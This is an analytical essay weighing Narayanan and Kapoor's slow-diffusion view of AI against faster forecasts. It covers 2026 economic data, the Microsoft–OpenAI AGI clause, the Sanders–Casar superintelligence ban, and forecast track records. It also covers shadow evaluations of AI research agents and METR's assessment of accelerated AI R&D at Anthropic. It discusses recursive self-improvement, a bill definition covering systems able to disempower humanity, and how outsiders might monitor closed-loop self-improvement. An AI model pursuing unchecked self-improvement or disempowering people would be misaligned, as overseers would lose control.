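American economic data from the spring of 2026 showed no sudden change. A May 2026 post in the pair's newsletter notes that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepts their view of jobs. GDP growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in occupations that had seemed easy to automate.

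These figures fit slow diffusion, but they do not show how many people were using AI or how much they used it. They are also weak evidence against the view of the AI Futures Project, whose writers expect the major economic changes to come after AI has accelerated AI research. Rapid adoption inside a few laboratories would barely change national averages. Narayanan and Kapoor also want early warning of recursive self-improvement, because they think it could cause some sudden effects even if wider diffusion stays slow.

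### Their advice to governments

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AGI is not a milestone, a "Manhattan Project for AGI" makes little sense. Nobody could tell when the project had succeeded or how much more money it needed, and more capable models would not remove the obstacles to using them. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should instead support diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy. In 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones in models, but they thought China was well behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training. They saw America's lead in these areas as its real advantage.

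They applied the same reasoning to export controls on AI chips, which might widen the American lead by a few months. That matters little if AI's effects take decades. A post in their newsletter the following May called the controls "a modest intervention" on which reasonable people can disagree, but said they were far less effective at keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation. Nuclear nonproliferation could at least rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI.

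The 2025 argument has a gap, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI for later essays. An army does not have to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise, so a lead of several months could matter more in military use. The 2026 post acknowledges that attackers can also cause harm without waiting for slow organisational adoption. On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead that society can strengthen its defences.

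### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a company's declaration of AGI would have "no implications for businesses". This was wrong for at least two businesses, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the terms that Microsoft (2025) published that October, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and its Azure cloud kept exclusive access to OpenAI's API, until AGI. Revenue sharing would continue until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had built AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then or after 2030, whichever came first.

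The companies dropped much of this six months later. In April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". News reports said the AGI clause had been removed. The announcement doesn't mention AGI and leaves unclear what happened to the research rights, but under its terms the payments and the main licence no longer depend on any declaration of AGI.

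AGI was actionable here only because a contract made it so, and even then the companies needed a panel to decide whether it had arrived. They later chose fixed dates, citing greater predictability as a benefit, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would have advised. But the change doesn't clearly support their view, because OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell through other cloud providers and may have wanted that anyway.

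### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would attach criminal penalties to a definition of this kind. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not become law and is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

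*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, defines superintelligence partly by behaviour. The definition covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that current models already qualify, depending on how broad the range must be. The later report in Fortune describes a system that "exceeds" human ability, which is a stricter test. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. By Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, this mixes capability with power, because success would depend on the system's access and on everyone else's defences.

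The bill also bans systems with any one of six "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article, quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. When the bill's sponsors announced it, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, the ban would cover AI that companies already use.

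This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about definitions, but it does not rule out legal thresholds. Speed limits work even though nothing special happens at exactly 70 miles an hour, because police can measure speed. A limit on AI would likewise need something that inspectors could measure. The precursor list at least names particular abilities, including automated AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want to monitor.

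They would probably still oppose a ban. The May 2026 post in their newsletter sets a higher bar for government action that comes before any harm occurs, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The Sanders bill would act before harm occurs and, where the danger is misuse by others, would restrict people not directly responsible, though it would go through Congress in the ordinary way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, also opposes the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supports a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thinks a permanent, unilateral ban goes too far.

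## How fast AI is advancing, and whose forecasts have held up

In December 2024, Narayanan and colleagues urged journalists and policymakers to stop deferring to AI companies' predictions. Insiders have private information, such as how an unreleased model performs. But several companies were close to the frontier and some published their models and methods, so Narayanan and colleagues thought this information put insiders at most a few months ahead, which hardly matters in a three-year forecast. They also thought technical expertise gave insiders little advantage, since universities have as much of it and most AI forecasts just extend a trend.

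Insiders had also been wrong before. They were too optimistic about self-driving cars for most of a decade, partly because progress depended on how much testing the public would tolerate on its roads. And they have commercial motives. Ilya Sutskever had reason to promote scaling at OpenAI, which needed to raise money. When he later ran a startup with much less capital, he began to talk about running out of data.

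Narayanan and colleagues wanted someone to systematically check a decade of insiders' predictions. Nobody seems to have done that, but someone has now checked a shorter period.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts by several groups with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

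Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, was also too cautious. Todd expected models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it was already $100 billion in July.

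This counts against the advice to ignore insiders, because the obvious alternatives did worse. But it does not show that company leaders have special foresight. People who are always optimistic will look right when progress is fast, but they looked wrong about self-driving cars, where progress was slow. Todd doesn't recommend taking company leaders literally either. The rule that would have worked was to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

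The revenue figure is probably the better evidence of the two, since developers can train a model for a benchmark but have to persuade customers to pay. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic alone took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Narayanan and colleagues had called the connection between better capabilities and economic impact "extremely weak". That is hard to reconcile with sales this large, although buyers don't necessarily gain as much from AI as they spend on it.

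They also asked in their post whether progress was slowing, but declined to predict. Progress had already sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI also reports a speed-up in October 2024, two months before the post came out, on a METR measure of how long a task AI agents can complete.

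### How *AI 2027* has done

Most forecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress, but the AI Futures Project overestimated it. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the progress predicted for one year takes about 18 months. In July 2026, based on a preliminary analysis, they raised the figure to about 75 percent. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace.

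They graded their own predictions, and the result depends somewhat on the method. In the original grading, averaging individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75 percent, but they considered that a worse guide. If progress continued at 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its rapid climb to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

Narayanan and Kapoor gave few numerical forecasts with dates, so nobody can grade their record in the same way. A prediction that economic change will take decades is also very unlikely to be proved wrong in its first 18 months.

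### The case for a self-improvement loop

The two camps disagree most about recursive self-improvement, which the AI Futures Project expected to begin within two to ten years. In its scenario, AI first takes over all the coding at a leading laboratory. The laboratory then works through research ideas faster and builds a better model, which speeds up the next round.

The Knight essay argued that AI faces speed limits, including the need to gather data from the real world. The project replied that AI systems can learn to get by with less data. People learn to drive in tens of hours, so learning from little data is possible, and finding out how is the kind of problem automated researchers would work on. The forecast also doesn't require a sudden break, since something that doubles every month grows smoothly and is 4,096 times as large after a year.

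Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, answer that other bottlenecks may remain even if AI gets much better at research. Computing power may run short, and some experiments have to happen in the real world. They also expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing anything down. For example, few people worried about powering data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them.

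Their argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If AI makes a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Total speed-up if AI does that share 100 times faster | Total speed-up if AI does it instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 10 |
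| 99% | 50 | 100 |

Narayanan and Kapoor write that even a hundredfold speed-up in the parts AI can do would bring only a small gain overall. That is right if AI can do half the work. But if it can do nine tenths, a decade of research would take about 13 months, which is a large gain. So we can't tell whether the overall gain would be small without knowing how much of AI research AI can do.

### The shadow evaluations

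Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), including Narayanan, tried to find out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Most tests of automated research give an agent a number to improve, such as how fast a small model trains. They wanted to test research in which nobody can say in advance what success looks like. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

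One question was whether researchers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's parameters. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that predicts from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data changes in harmless ways. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, further credit for running experiments, and access to the open web.

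The reviewers rejected both papers. The personality paper scored 2 out of 6, and the alarm paper scored 1, the lowest possible score. In the alarm paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, which failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

The engineering went much better. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed their own technical problems, except for one software bug that the team had to patch. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

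Kirgis and colleagues traced the rejections to five failings: poor judgment of what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to problems, an inability to abandon a failing approach, poor use of resources, and a tendency to forget instructions. Both agents began with reasonable ideas, close to the human authors' first attempts, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. The personality agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and made no fundamental change to its approach after that.

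Each agent could send drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which pointed out many of the flaws that human experts later found and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

The alarm experiment went wrong in similar ways when it was repeated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did find a realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and produced nothing novel.

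The team acknowledges several limitations. The sample was only two papers. The reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and had their own preferred solutions, and one member of the core team had co-authored the original alarm paper. The human authors had worked for months and used far more computing power. The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Some of the team, including Narayanan and Kapoor, were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

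Biased reviewing probably does not explain such low scores, because the agents' own AI reviewer also rejected the drafts. The small sample is a bigger problem, as is the chance that the result will soon be out of date. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to check agents' work in reinforcement learning and train agents to do better. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but they had no good papers to test the reviewers on.

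### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided evidence from inside a company. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

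METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders can't resolve the uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

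If the doubling is real, Anthropic's researchers must be working more than twice as fast, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), because progress comes partly from more training computation and partly from better algorithms. Suppose algorithms supplied 60 percent of the old rate and computation 40 percent. If computation contributes no more than before, doubling the total means raising the contribution of algorithms from 60 to 160 percent of the old rate, or about 2.7 times. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

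Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour, $L$, and computing power for experiments, $C$. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally:

$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With $C$ unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that AI makes Anthropic's researchers roughly ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

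A tenfold gain in labour that only doubles progress implies a severe bottleneck, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But Cotra's formula sets no upper limit on the speedup. A hundredfold increase in labour would make algorithmic progress ten times as fast, whereas Amdahl's law, with half the work sped up, limits the gain to a factor of two. The difference is whether more and better thinking can make up for experiments that researchers lack the computing power to run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

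### Why both findings can be true

A company can double its pace without an agent that can carry out a research project alone. People can choose the questions and judge the results while agents write the code and run the experiments, which Kirgis and colleagues found agents do well. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, which the shadow evaluations were designed to avoid. The models differed too, since METR's data included Anthropic models that the public could not use.

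Narayanan and Kapoor expected fast progress wherever success is easy to check, so a doubling on well-specified tasks does not contradict them. They do not expect such gains to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress, but they may be wrong if most frontier AI development consists of improving measurable scores. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of it does. Better tests may not settle this soon, because the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update on public models.

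### Anthropic's threshold and what insiders knew

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

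That makes the announcement partly an insider's forecast, of the kind that Narayanan and colleagues told people to distrust. The company also has a commercial motive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of its business plan. But commercial motives do not always lead to exaggeration. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

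Anthropic's private information also turned out to matter more than Narayanan and colleagues had allowed. A lead of a few months, which may be trivial when a trend is steady, matters much more when the trend is changing. Mowshowitz writes that one could still argue from public models alone that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, but the internal models made that hard to maintain. Even well-informed outsiders were surprised. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year.

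In a September 2026 Substack note about a chart of automation at Anthropic, Narayanan proposed regulating closed-loop self-improvement. A regulator would need to know how much of the loop a company had closed, and most of that information is available only to the company. METR's assessment is an early example of how an outsider might check it, but so much is redacted that the public has to trust METR's conclusions.
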